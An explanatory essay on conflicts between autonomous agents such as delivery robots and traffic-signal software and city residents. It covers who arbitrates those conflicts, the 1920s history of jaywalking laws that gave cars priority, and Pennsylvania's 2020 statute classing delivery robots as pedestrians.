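# Conflicts between autonomous agents and residents in smart cities, and who arbitrates them

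## What autonomous agents in a smart city are, and how they come into conflict with residents

Autonomous agents in cities are machines and programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal someone has set for them. Delivery robots use the sidewalk, driverless taxis use the road, and software times traffic signals, picks routes for drivers and controls heating in buildings. The residents around them need to walk safely, sleep, keep warm and have privacy. A conflict arises when an agent's goal and a resident's need require the same strip of pavement or the same minute of green light. A person or a program then decides which takes priority.

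In one such conflict, on October 14, 2026, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, stood in front of an Uber Eats delivery robot on a sidewalk in central Philadelphia. She had been doing this for months to protest against companies that replace human couriers. *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (Hunt, 2026) reports that police officers asked her to step aside and let the robot finish its delivery, and arrested her for disorderly conduct when she kept refusing. She plans to contest the charge, citing her right to protest. She told CNN that until her arrest she had assumed she "had more rights than the robot" (Hindustan Times, *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*). Pennsylvania classes these robots as pedestrians, though they must yield to people on foot. Marvin also drew a comparison with the streets,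 which she thinks people surrendered to cars long ago.

### Agents, principals and bystanders

*Agent* here means a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal someone has given it. A signal controller that measures the queue and picks the next phase is an agent, unlike a traffic light on a fixed timer. A *mobile agent* has a body that moves itself through shared space, such as the robot on the Philadelphia sidewalk. A *principal* is a person, company or public body that an agent acts for. The robot's principals were Avride, which operates it; Uber Eats, which sells the service; and a customer waiting for lunch. A *bystander* is someone affected by an agent who neither uses it nor agreed to its presence. Marvin was a bystander, though an unusual one because she sought out the conflict.

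Many urban agents have no body. In *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents*, Han, Ning and colleagues (2025) use the term "semi-embodied" for the newest of these, which are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and interact with the city through databases and control interfaces. Their history begins in the 1980s with traffic signals that followed preset rules but adjusted to sensor readings. Agents that learn by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward for each action, followed from about 2015. Those controlling traffic signals usually aimed to minimize vehicle delay and queue length. Neither measure includes pedestrians' waiting time, so a controller can score perfectly on both while keeping people waiting to cross.

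In Lupetti, Smit and Cila's working description (*Near Future Cities of Things*, 2018), a *smart city* has sensors throughout its infrastructure that feed a digital layer for monitoring traffic, energy and the use of space. They expected agents to join that layer next, and by 2026 this had happened. According to *Smart Cities in the Agentic AI Era* (2026), Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was selling more than 500,000 rides a week in ten US cities, over 15,000 driverless delivery vehicles were on Chinese roads by mid-2025, and 36 cleaning robots were sweeping a single sub-district of Shenzhen. It also describes "city brain" platforms, which pool data from cameras, signals and phones. In Hangzhou, the platform retimes traffic lights itself when it detects a jam, where an older system would have alerted an operator.

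### Ambient intelligence and a warning from 2004

The idea that surroundings should respond to people is older than most of these machines. In 1991 the computer scientist Mark Weiser described "ubiquitous computing", in which computers work unnoticed in the background of daily life. *Ambient intelligence* is a related term for surroundings fitted with sensors, computers and controls that respond to the people in them. *Social Economic and Ethical Implications of Ambient Intelligence and Ubiquitous Computing* traces the term to a 1999 vision statement by ISTAG, a European Union advisory group. *AmI Innovation Narrative* recounts how research leaders at the electronics company Philips promoted the vision, and Brey (2006) sums it up as ubiquitous computing combined with intelligent user interfaces. In the early descriptions, the environment recognizes whoever is present, which on a public street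 includes everyone, not just customers.

Some of the people building such systems saw early that control over them would be contested. Chin, Callaghan and colleagues, whose group at the University of Essex had fitted out a student's bed-sitting room with agents that learned the occupant's habits, wrote *Pervasive Computing and Urban Development* (2004) for a United Nations forum on cities in Barcelona. They asked readers to imagine networked agents in every object, with companies, governments and individuals wanting to control them for their own ends. Privacy worried them most, but they also asked who would write the agents' rules. They expected investors to want rules that protected investors, and residents to want something quite different. They thought vested interests and commercial companies would write the rules unless society intervened.

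*Intelligent Habitats and the Future* (Clarke, Pounds-Cornish and Callaghan, 2000) gave the warning in almost the same words four years earlier, but named only "small vested interest groups". Companies were a later addition, and a good one. In Glendale, California, delivery robots appeared without notice, and councillors did not at first know which firm had supplied them. "No one asked us for permission," councillor Ardy Kassakhian says in MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*.

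### Individual and societal needs

Residents have both individual and societal needs, and autonomous agents can bring the two into conflict. Individual needs are those of one person in one place, such as safe passage, quiet, warmth, or privacy. Societal needs are those residents have in common, such as streets an ambulance can get through, clean air, or equal access to public space.

*Smart Cities in the Agentic AI Era* reports that Hangzhou's platform brought emergency teams to their destinations seven minutes sooner and raised average driving speeds by about 15 percent. Few residents would give up these gains, but keeping a light green for an ambulance makes traffic on the side street wait, and averages do not show who waited longer so that others could move. Heating raises the same problem. A building that turns its radiators down helps keep the air clean for everyone but leaves one tenant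 cold. Clarke and colleagues chose to make their agents put the individual occupant's comfort above saving energy, but they could have chosen the reverse.

Delivery robots divide residents too. Their operators say they cut traffic and emissions, which would benefit society. John Roberts of Chicago, who has since petitioned for their suspension, told MyJoyOnline that his family had to dodge one on the only part of the street set aside for walking. The robots may also help some people with disabilities while hindering others. Tu's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* describes how the operator Coco reports obstacles its robots meet, such as badly parked scooters, to a navigation app for blind people, but critics say the robots obstruct wheelchair users. An arbiter therefore often can't simply side with residents against the machine, because there are residents on both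 sides.

### Three kinds of conflict

**An agent can work against its own user.** The Essex group described a program that learns its user comes home early on Tuesdays and turns up the heating before he arrives. If he stays out one Tuesday, it heats an empty flat at his expense. This is a nuisance, but he can override the program, retrain it or get rid of it, and the seller has a commercial reason to listen to him.

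**An agent can work against a bystander,** who has none of those remedies. In September 2025 Mark Chaney-Gay, who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter along a sidewalk in West Hollywood and tried to overtake a delivery robot. When he moved right, the robot did too. When he went left, it cut across him and braked, and they collided. He was unhurt, but says he would have fallen if he had been on his crutches. The robot had a rule to yield. CBS News' *West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision* (2025) reports the explanation from its operator, Serve Robotics, that the software that predicts where pedestrians mean to go, so that the robot can get out of their way, had instead put the robot in his way.

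**Agents can also work against each other, and residents bear the consequences.** Tu reports that a diner in Miami watched two delivery robots block each other until one backed out. A similar standoff in Hollywood in April 2026 was more serious because it took place beside police officers and paramedics who were treating a man in distress. Futurism's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* describes one robot backing away after half a minute while the other stayed less than a foot from the group until a stretcher took the man away, about three minutes later. Both robots appeared to belong to Serve Robotics, so even agents with the same principal may fail to coordinate. Agents with different principals usually coordinate less. *Smart Cities in the Agentic AI Era* finds that cleaning robots, patrol robots, delivery drones and city brains typically run as separate systems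 under different agencies or contractors and exchange little data.

It is hard to say how common these conflicts are. The reports of collisions and standoffs come from single videos and witnesses, and people do not film robots that pass without incident. In Santa Monica, where Coco runs 50 to 100 robots, the city official in charge told Tu that complaints were infrequent. But this is weak evidence that the robots cause little trouble, because a person who steps aside into the road seldom files a complaint.

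### A thought experiment: Amsterdam 2040

Lupetti and colleagues studied such conflicts using design fiction, a method in which researchers invent future products and tell a story about life with them. In their story, an eighteen-year-old student, Agathe, moves from a Mediterranean island to the Amsterdam of 2040 and describes the city to her mother. She is delighted in their first conversation but has doubts a few weeks later. Each of the five inventions she discusses illustrates one theme.

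| Theme | Invention | What troubles Agathe | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Drones that guard people walking alone at night | They nearly always pick out women | Can a machine choose whom to protect without using discriminatory traits? |
| Delegation | Robots that clean streets and air | A group stands beeping, and an onlooker cannot work out why | How can machines make their decisions understandable? |
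| Relationship | A chatty delivery robot | It remarks on her change of pizza and asks if she is ill | When is social behavior from a machine desirable? |
| Priority | Driverless buses with no fixed route | Some run slowly so that traffic flows better | Can people alter a machine's priorities? |
| Adaptation | A scarf that turns into a mask or a sleeping hood | It keeps inflating while its wearer talks to a woman he likes | Who has to adapt to whom? |

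The bus is the most instructive of these examples because nothing in it malfunctions. An algorithm computes each route from the passengers' destinations and the traffic, and at rush hour it holds some buses back while others go faster. Passengers never know which kind they have boarded. Some leave home early, others work on board, and most have stopped minding. The algorithm slows some buses because doing so can reduce total travel time. In a hypothetical case, slowing one bus delays its 20 passengers by five minutes each but saves 300 other travelers one minute each, for a net saving of 200 minutes. A program that minimizes total travel time will slow that bus even if one of the 20 is on her way to an exam.

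Agathe's mother asks whether a passenger in a hurry could choose a fast bus. Agathe answers that everybody would then choose it. This is a serious objection to letting people alter a machine's priorities, since everybody choosing the fast bus would undo the gain from the slow ones. Lupetti and colleagues refer to the "price of anarchy", the efficiency a system loses when people put their own needs and comfort first. A city could still let each passenger claim a fast bus a few times a year, or tell people before boarding which bus they are getting. In the story, neither option exists, and only the passengers adapt.

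The guardian drones raise a harder problem because they set society's need for safe streets against an individual's need for privacy. They choose whom to follow based on the street, the hour, the lighting and how the person looks, and they carry a camera, a microphone and a loudspeaker to frighten off attackers. Agathe sees a young woman pulling up her jacket to hide from one. The drone is supposedly there to serve the woman, but she never asked for it and cannot send it away, so in practice she is a bystander.

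The story is fiction, so it cannot show that any of this will happen, and its inventors deliberately took no side for or against the technology. It is useful because it clearly separates bad design from conflict. Better software might fix the problem with the scarf, but it cannot settle whether twenty people should lose five minutes for the sake of three hundred others.

### Control for users, none for bystanders

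The most direct way to stop agents from overriding people is to put people in charge of them. Norbert Streitz, a researcher in ambient intelligence, argues for this in *Grand challenges for ambient intelligence and implications for design contexts* (Streitz, Charitos and colleagues, 2019). He describes a trade-off between human control and automation, and thinks designers have gone too far toward automation. Automated systems make errors, cope badly with anything outside the routine, and often cannot explain their decisions. He expects progress to fix some of the errors and rigidity, but not the opacity. He says people should "own the loop", meaning that the user or citizen should be able to set how much the system does by itself. He concedes that there is too much data for people to make every decision, and that designers must build in this control over automation from the start.

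Opting out is practical for a user. Uber Eats lets customers decline robot delivery, as Infobae's *Bloquear robots que hacen domicilios puede llevarte a la cárcel* (2026) notes, but a person walking past the robot has no such setting. Streitz describes part of this difficulty in his discussion of privacy. Several smart environments may overlap in public space with no clear boundary, and people usually do not know what is monitoring them, so they cannot tell what to opt out of. *Seven HCI Grand Challenges* (Stephanidis, Salvendy and colleagues, 2019) adds that people will operate such environments without meaning to, since location and posture can serve as commands. Chaney-Gay's movements were likewise the input to the robot's prediction software, and he had no way to correct how it interpreted them.

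Giving every passer-by a stop button would not solve this either, because anyone could then halt any delivery, including one that a housebound customer depends on. Marvin's protest works as an improvised stop button, and she estimates that it usually delays a robot by 10 to 15 minutes. Unlike users, who can have controls, bystanders mostly need someone to decide on their behalf.

### When an arbiter can act

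An *arbiter* is the person, body or program that decides between an agent's goal and a resident's need. It can decide at three moments, all of which occur in the Philadelphia case.

Governments can settle some conflicts in advance by making rules. Pennsylvania's legislature decided in 2020 that delivery robots may use sidewalks but must yield to pedestrians. Toronto has kept robots off its sidewalks since 2021. Such rules give everyone notice, and the public can debate them first, but they have to be general. Pennsylvania's yielding rule, for example, offers little guidance about a pedestrian who stands still on purpose.

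Some conflicts are arbitrated **at runtime**, while the agents are operating. On Filbert Street the arbiter was a police officer, who told Marvin to move. More often it is software, because a robot that meets a scooter has only a second or two to react. Chin and colleagues describe the ranking implicit in their own agents. The agents first obey safety limits set by law or the manufacturer, then privacy limits set by the user or community, then instructions from the building's stakeholders, and only then keep the system itself running. Engineers wrote that order in advance, and the program applied it case by case. *Stakeholders* in this work meant owners and occupiers, so someone outside the building could rely on little beyond the safety limits. Chin and colleagues also thought the machines of 2004 could not mediate between occupants who disagreed. Language-model agents can now consult regulations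 and reason about a dispute in words, which weakens that objection, but greater skill does not give a program the authority to rank one resident's need above another's.

**Some conflicts are settled afterwards, by complaint, penalty or court.** Marvin can argue her case before a judge, with time and evidence that the officer did not have. According to Infobae, operators can also be fined $25 to $1,000 for breaking Pennsylvania's rules. But a later decision cannot undo a fall, and it depends on some authority considering the harm its responsibility. The sheriff's department did not investigate the West Hollywood collision, because no crime had occurred. Chaney-Gay was left with a statement of regret from the company whose robot had hit him.

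## How traffic rules gave cars priority over people on foot

Carolyn Marvin is right that American pedestrians lost the streets to cars. They lost most of them between about 1910 and 1930. The car was then a new machine in a space that people on foot already used, though unlike an autonomous agent, it had a driver who made the choices. How cars gained priority there is well documented, including who paid for the signs.

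### When cars were the intruders

In 1910, streetcars, wagons, pushcart sellers, pedestrians and playing children shared the roadway of an American city. Cities had let electric streetcars run along their main streets, where they already endangered people. But by custom, anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others could use the street. In *Street Rivals*, the historian Peter Norton (2007) found that most people, including many motorists, thought a driver who outpaced the older vehicles was solely to blame for any harm that followed.

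People bought cars largely for their speed, so ordinary driving broke the custom. According to Norton, traffic killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Half the pedestrians killed in cities were children under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*.

People blamed the drivers. Safety parades included floats that showed cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to their children. Most judges defended pedestrians' claim to the roadway. One in Chicago ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city and not to motorists, and another Illinois judge later struck down a city rule requiring people to cross at right angles or on a crosswalk. A safety expert said in 1923 that juries made the car's owner pay almost regardless of fault.

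The obvious remedy was to slow cars down. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was 10 miles per hour, but police could hardly enforce such limits, and campaigners began to ask for governors, devices that stop a car from exceeding a set speed. In 1923 more than a tenth of Cincinnati's population, 42,000 people, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring governors set at 25 miles per hour. Car interests defeated it with an expensive campaign, by seven to one according to a headline in the *Cincinnati Enquirer*. In Norton's account, the car clubs, dealers and manufacturers, who called themselves "motordom", learned from this scare more than from anything else that they had to change what people thought streets were for.

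### The invention of jaywalking

A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and a "jaywalker" was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. At first, "jaywalker" could mean someone who blocked the sidewalk by not keeping right. Motorists then applied the insult to people in the roadway, partly in reply to "joy rider", the pedestrians' insult for a reckless driver. When New York's police commissioner used "jaywalker" in 1915 for anyone who crossed in the middle of a block, the *New York Times* called it "a truly shocking name".

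Some cities had rules against jaywalking before most people had heard the word. Norton told Hill (2025) that Minneapolis and Boston regulated pedestrians by 1910 but barely enforced the rules, and that Kansas City, Missouri, had a law in 1912 and enforced it. KCUR's *Free to jaywalk* (2026) dates the Kansas City ban to 1911 and gives the fines as $5 to $50. Norton told the station that one motive was to settle who would be liable when a car hit someone. Enforcement was unpopular. A local safety expert reported that some women hit policemen with their parasols, and the police relaxed their efforts.

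The campaigners tried embarrassing pedestrians because fines alone would not clear the roadway. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1921, Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they had just jaywalked. One couple collected about 15 cards by deliberately crossing everywhere except at the crosswalks. At a New York parade, a clown playing a jaywalker let a slow Model T bump him repeatedly.

Motordom also tried to influence how newspapers covered accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave reporters forms for recording accidents, used the completed forms to assign blame itself, and sent the statistics back for publication. George Graham, who ran the scheme, announced before the first forms came in that most accidents would prove to be the pedestrian's fault. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 119 articles that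 used some form of "jaywalker" in all the years through 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone. These counts are good evidence that the word spread quickly, but they don't show how much the industry's forms contributed. Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, suspected at the time that the forms were responsible, and called much of the talk about jaywalkers a smoke screen.

### The Los Angeles ordinance

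The campaign first produced a lasting law in Los Angeles. In July 1924, the Los Angeles Traffic Commission hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old finishing a doctorate at Harvard, to write a traffic code. Car interests dominated the commission, and its president was a salesman for the carmaker Studebaker. McClintock told the press that the old common-law rule giving walkers and drivers equal rights in every part of the roadway had to give way to modern transportation. The city council passed his ordinance in November, and it took effect in January 1925. Downtown, pedestrians had to keep to crosswalks and obey signals, and jaywalkers faced fines.

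The Automobile Club of Southern California paid for signs forbidding jaywalking before the word appeared in the traffic code. It later persuaded the city to delay enforcing new traffic rules while it prepared the public. Every radio station in the city broadcast talks on the rules each night for a week. Police then blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, and most went back to the curb while an amused crowd watched. Avoiding arrests also kept the ordinance away from judges who might have ruled it contrary to common law. Police made more arrests later, once people were used to the rule.

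In return, the ordinance required drivers to stop for a pedestrian who raised a hand at a downtown crossing without a signal. Almost nobody used this right. The *Los Angeles Times* explained that "no pedestrian believed" the cars would stop, and so nobody was hurt. The pedestrian had a *formal right*, which is one granted by law, but the driver had the *effective right*, which is the ability to go in practice without giving way, because a pedestrian who tested the law risked being run over.

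Norton describes how automotive interests spread Los Angeles's methods to other cities in the late 1920s with the backing of the US Department of Commerce. The department's 1928 street-safety conference produced a Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance that city councils could adopt. By 1930, he concludes, most people accepted that a pedestrian who obstructed vehicles was in the wrong, though many still crossed wherever they liked.

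### Did motordom win, or did people choose cars?

Some historians give the lobby less credit. Norton cites Scott Bottles, who concluded from a study of Los Angeles that the public decided to make room for cars because it preferred them to mass transit. He also cites John Rae, who wrote of Americans' "love affair" with the motor vehicle. Some of Norton's own evidence fits their view. The well-funded campaign in Cincinnati probably swayed votes, but a seven-to-one defeat is hard to explain by advertising alone. The auto club's leader, E. B. Lefferts, admitted that pedestrian control was easy to sell to a "motor-minded" population. Norton also acknowledges that the *Los Angeles Times* may have favored cars because its readers did.

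Both accounts can be partly right, because they concern different choices. A family that bought a car chose to drive, but it did not also choose to take the roadway away from children or to let drivers pass houses at 40 miles per hour. Cincinnati is the only place in Norton's article where voters decided directly on something like the second choice, about the rules of the street, and they sided with the cars.

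### Seconds at the crossing

Today, who goes first often depends on a signal that an engineer has timed using a manual. The current US manual on traffic control devices dates from 2023, and California's amended version of the relevant chapter is Caltrans' *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026). People may step off the curb during the *walk interval*, which usually lasts at least 7 seconds. Those already crossing can finish during the *clearance time* that follows, marked mostly by a flashing hand and a countdown. Engineers should make the clearance time long enough for someone walking at 3.5 feet per second to cross. Before 2009, the US figure was 4 feet per second.

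Take a street 60 feet wide:

| Walking speed | Time needed to cross 60 feet |
|---|---|
| 4 feet per second | 15 seconds |
| 3.5 feet per second | 17 seconds |
| 2.8 feet per second | 21 seconds |
| 2.5 feet per second | 24 seconds |

A woman who walks at 2.5 feet per second and steps off the curb just as the walk interval ends has 17 seconds to cross. She covers about 43 feet in that time, so she is still 17 feet from the far curb, in the path of the cars, when the cross traffic is allowed to start. If she leaves the curb the instant the walk sign lights, she has 7 more seconds and just makes it, but she runs out of time if she starts from six feet behind the curb.

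The manual has a second check, meant partly for such people. The walk interval and clearance time together should be long enough for someone to cross at 3 feet per second, starting from the push button, or from six feet behind the curb if there is no button. On this street without a button, that means 66 feet in 22 seconds. The signal already allows 24 seconds, so the check adds no time. With a 7-second walk interval and no button, it adds time only where the crossing is wider than 105 feet.

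A speed of 2.5 feet per second is not unusually slow for an older person who has trouble walking. *Why didn't the senior citizen cross the road* reports that 1,110 older people in the UK with some limitation in mobility averaged almost exactly that, 0.77 meters per second. Only 17 of them comfortably walked at 1.2 meters per second, the speed that UK crossings require. *Crossing the road in time* (Webb, Bell and colleagues, 2017) found that, in the general population of England aged 60 and over, only one in ten measured walking speeds was fast enough. The American standard is now slightly slower, at about 1.07 meters per second, so these shares do not apply exactly there, but it clearly still leaves many people too little time to cross.

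Caltrans advises engineers to consider timing signals for a slower walking speed, 2.8 feet per second, where older or disabled people routinely cross. At busy intersections, engineers may also show the walk sign a moment before parallel traffic gets its green light. Cities are not required to adopt either measure.

Many signals also turn green for drivers automatically when a sensor detects their car, while pedestrians have to find and press a button to get a walk sign. Some buttons give extra crossing time when held down for two seconds, which helps slow walkers who know about the feature and can reach the button. But where such a button exists, engineers may base the ordinary clearance time on a walking speed of up to 4 feet per second, which cuts it from 17 seconds to 15 on the 60-foot street. A slow walker who only taps the button can therefore get less time than if the city had never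 installed the feature. The manual also allows sensors that follow a person across and hold the signal, which would avoid this problem.

A city might hesitate to slow everything down because engineers usually grade intersections by *level of service*, which runs from A to F. At a signal, the grade depends on the average delay per vehicle. Up to 10 seconds earns an A, and more than 80 seconds earns an F. The AAA Foundation (2018) used the same measures in pedestrian research, to assess slower walking speeds at intersections in Florida and Minnesota.

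If giving pedestrians 7 more seconds to finish crossing delays 1,000 vehicles an hour by an average of 3 seconds each, the engineer's table shows 50 minutes of added delay every hour. The table leaves out the benefit to a pedestrian who now has time to reach the curb, and it counts a bus with 40 passengers the same as a car with one. Signal timing can therefore favor cars even if no one in the engineer's office has anything against pedestrians.

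### Who paid the penalty, and what happened after repeal

Jaywalking laws lasted about a century, but police enforced them against few people and mostly in certain places. In New York City, a city of more than 8 million, officers issued 867 summonses in 2024, according to the New York City Council. *Crossing against the light* (Marcelo, 2024) cites the repeal's sponsor as saying that more than 90 percent of 2023 tickets went to Black and Latino people. Michigan Public (2024) gives a lower share, 77 percent, for the 786 pedestrian-related summonses of early 2024. About half the city's residents are Black or Hispanic.

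Black residents also received a disproportionate share of jaywalking tickets elsewhere. In Sacramento, they were 15 percent of the population and received 111 of the 233 tickets issued in 2016, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. KPBS (2021) found from police data that in San Diego they were 6 percent of the population and 16 percent of those cited between 2015 and mid-2021.

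Population shares are a rough baseline, because some people walk more than others and on worse streets. *Jaywalking in California* (Santos, Lutzker and Griswold, 2026) suggests that wide roads with few crosswalks encourage people in neglected neighborhoods to cross mid-block, which would produce some of the disparity in stops even if every officer were fair. Street design is unlikely to explain all of the disparity in New York. When officers ticket a few hundred people in a city where nearly everybody jaywalks, who gets a ticket depends mainly on where the officers stand and whom they stop.

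Several places have withdrawn the penalties. In late 2020, Virginia barred police from stopping someone just for jaywalking, according to Disability Rights California. California's change took effect in January 2023. Crossing mid-block is still technically illegal there, one of the bill's authors told LAist, but officers should not cite anyone unless there is an immediate hazard. New York went further with a repeal that became law in October 2024. Kansas City, which had helped introduce the penalties, was the first major US city to repeal its ordinance outright.

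Opponents expected more deaths. A New York transportation official told the council that 34 percent of pedestrian deaths over five years involved people crossing mid-block or without the light (Streetsblog NYC, 2024). This is evidence that such crossings can be dangerous, but not that the ban prevented any deaths, since it was in force when all those people died. California's governor had a similar worry when he vetoed an earlier version of his state's bill in 2021.

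So far nobody has found an increase in pedestrian deaths or injuries after repeal. Streetsblog NYC (2024) cites state data showing no measurable effect on pedestrian safety in Virginia, and Streetsblog LA (2022) describes 2021 as a fairly typical year there for deaths and injuries. But this is a weak test, because most Virginians probably did not know the law had changed. In New York, vehicles killed 46 pedestrians in 2026 up to June 29, compared with 53 in the same period of 2025. Infobae's *Las muertes de peatones en Nueva York caen a su nivel más* (2026) reports that this is the lowest figure on record apart from 2020, and that the city credits speed cameras and redesigned streets. Deaths were also falling nationally, and *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) projects a 7 percent drop for 2025. New York's decline is therefore evidence against a large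 rise after repeal, but it does not show that repeal reduced deaths. The University of California's transportation institute (UC ITS) still lists its study, *Evaluating the Safety Effects of Decriminalizing Jaywalking on California Streets*, as in progress.

Selective policing can also outlast the law that allowed it. New York kept a separate offense of walking in the roadway where there is a sidewalk. Feuerherd (2026), in *Black and Hispanic Staten Islanders get nearly half of obscure pedestrian law*, reports 68 criminal summonses for it by November 2026. Officers in one Staten Island precinct wrote 30 of them, all but one to Black and Hispanic people. Phoenix, by contrast, has tightened enforcement. Its police have been allowed to cite jaywalkers without a warning since January 2026, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Phoenix Police begin issuing citations for jaywalking, standing in a median*.

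Repeal also falls short of restoring the equal right to the roadway that McClintock's ordinance took from pedestrians in Los Angeles. New Yorkers may now cross mid-block without breaking the law, but they still have to yield to traffic that has the right of way.

### The argument from cars to other machines

Marvin's comparison between robots and cars can be set out as an argument:

1. A rule gives a machine passage through a space that other people also use.
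2. Anyone who ignores the rule bears the legal risk and the risk to life and limb.
3. People therefore keep out of the way, and the machine's principal gains the use of the space.
4. New kinds of agent could gain space for their principals in the same way.

The record on cars supports the claim about risk well. A jaywalker could be fined and could also lose in court after a crash. Even now, someone who runs carelessly into a crosswalk is likely to be responsible for the accident, according to National Law Review's *The Liability Paradox of Vision Zero* (2026). The gain in space is just as clear. In *Inhabiting the Car* (2002), the sociologist John Urry estimated that car-only environments took up about a quarter of the land in London and nearly half of the land in Los Angeles. He described how the daily routines of pedestrians, children going to school and garbage collectors become obstacles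 to fast traffic.

This history does not show that a rule alone can give vehicles priority on a street. Cars were already dangerous enough to drive people off the roadway when judges still upheld pedestrians' rights. Kansas City had its ordinance for years before people obeyed it, and publicity made the law enforceable. A slow, light machine that frightens nobody would have to rely much more on the law, or on the police, than cars did.

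### Objections

**Cars have no rights.** Graham told his colleagues in the 1920s that pedestrians must learn that "automobiles have rights", but a car cannot own anything, want anything or be wronged. The driver can, and the driver has the right of way. The argument doesn't depend on the machine having rights, since the space goes to its principal. But if the rights belong to the driver, the conflict in the 1920s was between drivers and pedestrians who both wanted to get somewhere. A driver's wish to travel deserves weight too, even if not enough to put children off the street.

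**Elected bodies made the rules.** The Los Angeles council passed McClintock's ordinance, and Cincinnati voters rejected speed governors for cars. Legislators could also take the rules back, as they have in California and New York. Priority for cars therefore had more democratic backing than calling it theft suggests. A fair vote can make a transfer of space legitimate, though some people still lose space. But the backing was uneven, and the children who made up half of the pedestrian dead could not vote. Car interests paid for the drafting in Los Angeles. In Washington, D.C., commissioners appointed by Congress made an executive of the American Automobile Association the city's traffic director, and police under him arrested 83 pedestrians in one drive.

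Cars brought large benefits. Urry grants that they let people go where they like at any hour, and that much of modern social life would be impossible without them. But he adds that people need this flexibility partly because cities spread out to suit the car, and that those who cannot drive, such as children and people with impaired sight, find their own surroundings hard to get around. Norton writes in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* that many Americans of the 1920s saw the driver as a tyrant who took away other people's freedom. The benefits are a good reason for having cars, but the dispute was over the terms on which cars could use the street. A car limited to 25 miles per hour in Cincinnati would still have carried its owner to work, more slowly and with less danger to anybody in the way. Defenders of car priority have to show that the extra speed was worth the added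 danger.

**Sidewalk robots usually have to yield to pedestrians.** This is the strongest objection to the comparison with cars because it disputes the premise. Traffic law came to favor cars, whereas laws on delivery robots typically favor people on foot. Pedestrians in Los Angeles also had a formal right to stop cars, but it did them little good because they gave it up for fear of being hit. A person in good health can stand in front of a delivery robot without much fear, and so can mostly use the right in practice.

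The exceptions matter more. A person on crutches or in a wheelchair may be unable to test whether the robot will stop. A robot that stops has obeyed its duty to yield but may still be blocking a narrow sidewalk. The robot that Marvin blocked had no formal priority over her, but police cleared its path by arresting her. One arrest of a persistent protester is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows how robots could gain priority in practice without any change in the traffic code, if officers treat the delivery as the normal use of the sidewalk and the person as the obstruction. The police of the 1920s came to treat cars in much the same way after a decade of persuasion.

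### When the machine carries nobody

Drivers' best argument for priority was that someone in the car loses time when it waits for a pedestrian. That argument is weaker when the vehicle is empty. If a delivery robot waits, a customer gets lunch late and a company loses time when it could have used the robot elsewhere. Those interests matter, especially if the customer cannot leave home, but the wait doesn't restrict the freedom of movement of anyone in the robot. Counting delay per vehicle hides this difference, because an empty driverless taxi held at a light for 30 seconds adds as much to the total as a full one. A count of people's delay would add nothing for the empty taxi.

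Cities can also slow down empty machines more easily than private cars. Cincinnati's petitioners wanted a speed-limiting device on every private car, and owners resented it. A city can require the few operators who control all the robots' software to keep them to walking pace, or to make them wait until a wheelchair has passed. If machines reliably stopped and pedestrians came to trust that they would, the raised hand of 1925 could become useful again.

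Other differences favor robots over pedestrians. Jeering worked on pedestrians, and to some degree on joy riders, because people mind looking foolish, but it doesn't work on robots. Urry observed that traffic already deprives people on the street of eye contact with the drivers passing them. A robot also has no one aboard to apologize, take a complaint or receive a ticket. Every car in the 1920s needed a driver, which limited how many could be on the street at once. But a company can send out as many robots as it can pay for and the city will allow, so even robots that always give way could crowd a sidewalk.

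## Delivery robots with the legal status of pedestrians

Until 2020, Pennsylvania's vehicle code defined a pedestrian as "a natural person afoot". The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1199* (2020), which became Act 106, kept individuals on foot in the definition and added both people with mobility disabilities using a wheelchair or similar device and *personal delivery devices*, the statute's name for delivery robots.

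Pittsburgh City Paper reported that the law passed with little public notice, mainly on Republican votes, and without the governor's signature. Delivery companies such as Amazon and FedEx had been the main backers of such bills. Pedestrian and accessibility advocates and labor unions such as the Teamsters opposed them.

### What the statute requires

In Pennsylvania, a personal delivery device carries cargo or goods, has a driving system that allows remote or autonomous operation, and weighs 550 pounds or less when empty. Some accounts incorrectly give the limit as 500 pounds, including a law firm's note by Jefferson and *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of disabled pedestrians. The limit is 550 pounds in both the bill and the state transportation department's *Bulletin No. 21-02* (PennDOT, 2021).

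Section 8516 of the code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets a robot travel at 12 miles per hour on sidewalks and crosswalks, and at 25 on a road or its shoulder. The robots now in Philadelphia weigh almost 150 pounds and go no faster than 5 miles per hour, according to PhillyVoice's *Robots to invade Center City sidewalks* (2026). A robot at the legal limits for weight and sidewalk speed would have about 21 times as much kinetic energy and could do far more harm in a collision.

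On a sidewalk or crosswalk, the robot must yield to all pedestrians and cyclists or steer safely around them. The new definition makes the robot a pedestrian too, so the rule, read literally, requires two robots that meet to yield to each other. The two robots in Miami got stuck in roughly this way.

Section 8516 does not address robots that block pedestrians' way. An early version of the bill would have barred robots from "unreasonably interfering" with pedestrians, but the legislature dropped that rule when it rewrote the bill. Pennsylvania's vehicle code is stricter with bicycles, which must not impede the normal movement of pedestrians when parked on a sidewalk.

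Operators must carry liability insurance of at least $100,000 per incident. In the first phase of operation, an employee stays within 30 feet of the robot and keeps it in sight. In the second, someone monitors it remotely and can take over. The department can waive the first phase for a company that has operated safely elsewhere. PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device* lists Avride as authorized for the second phase in Philadelphia since September 2025. Under the bill, an application the department has not approved within 30 days counts as approved.

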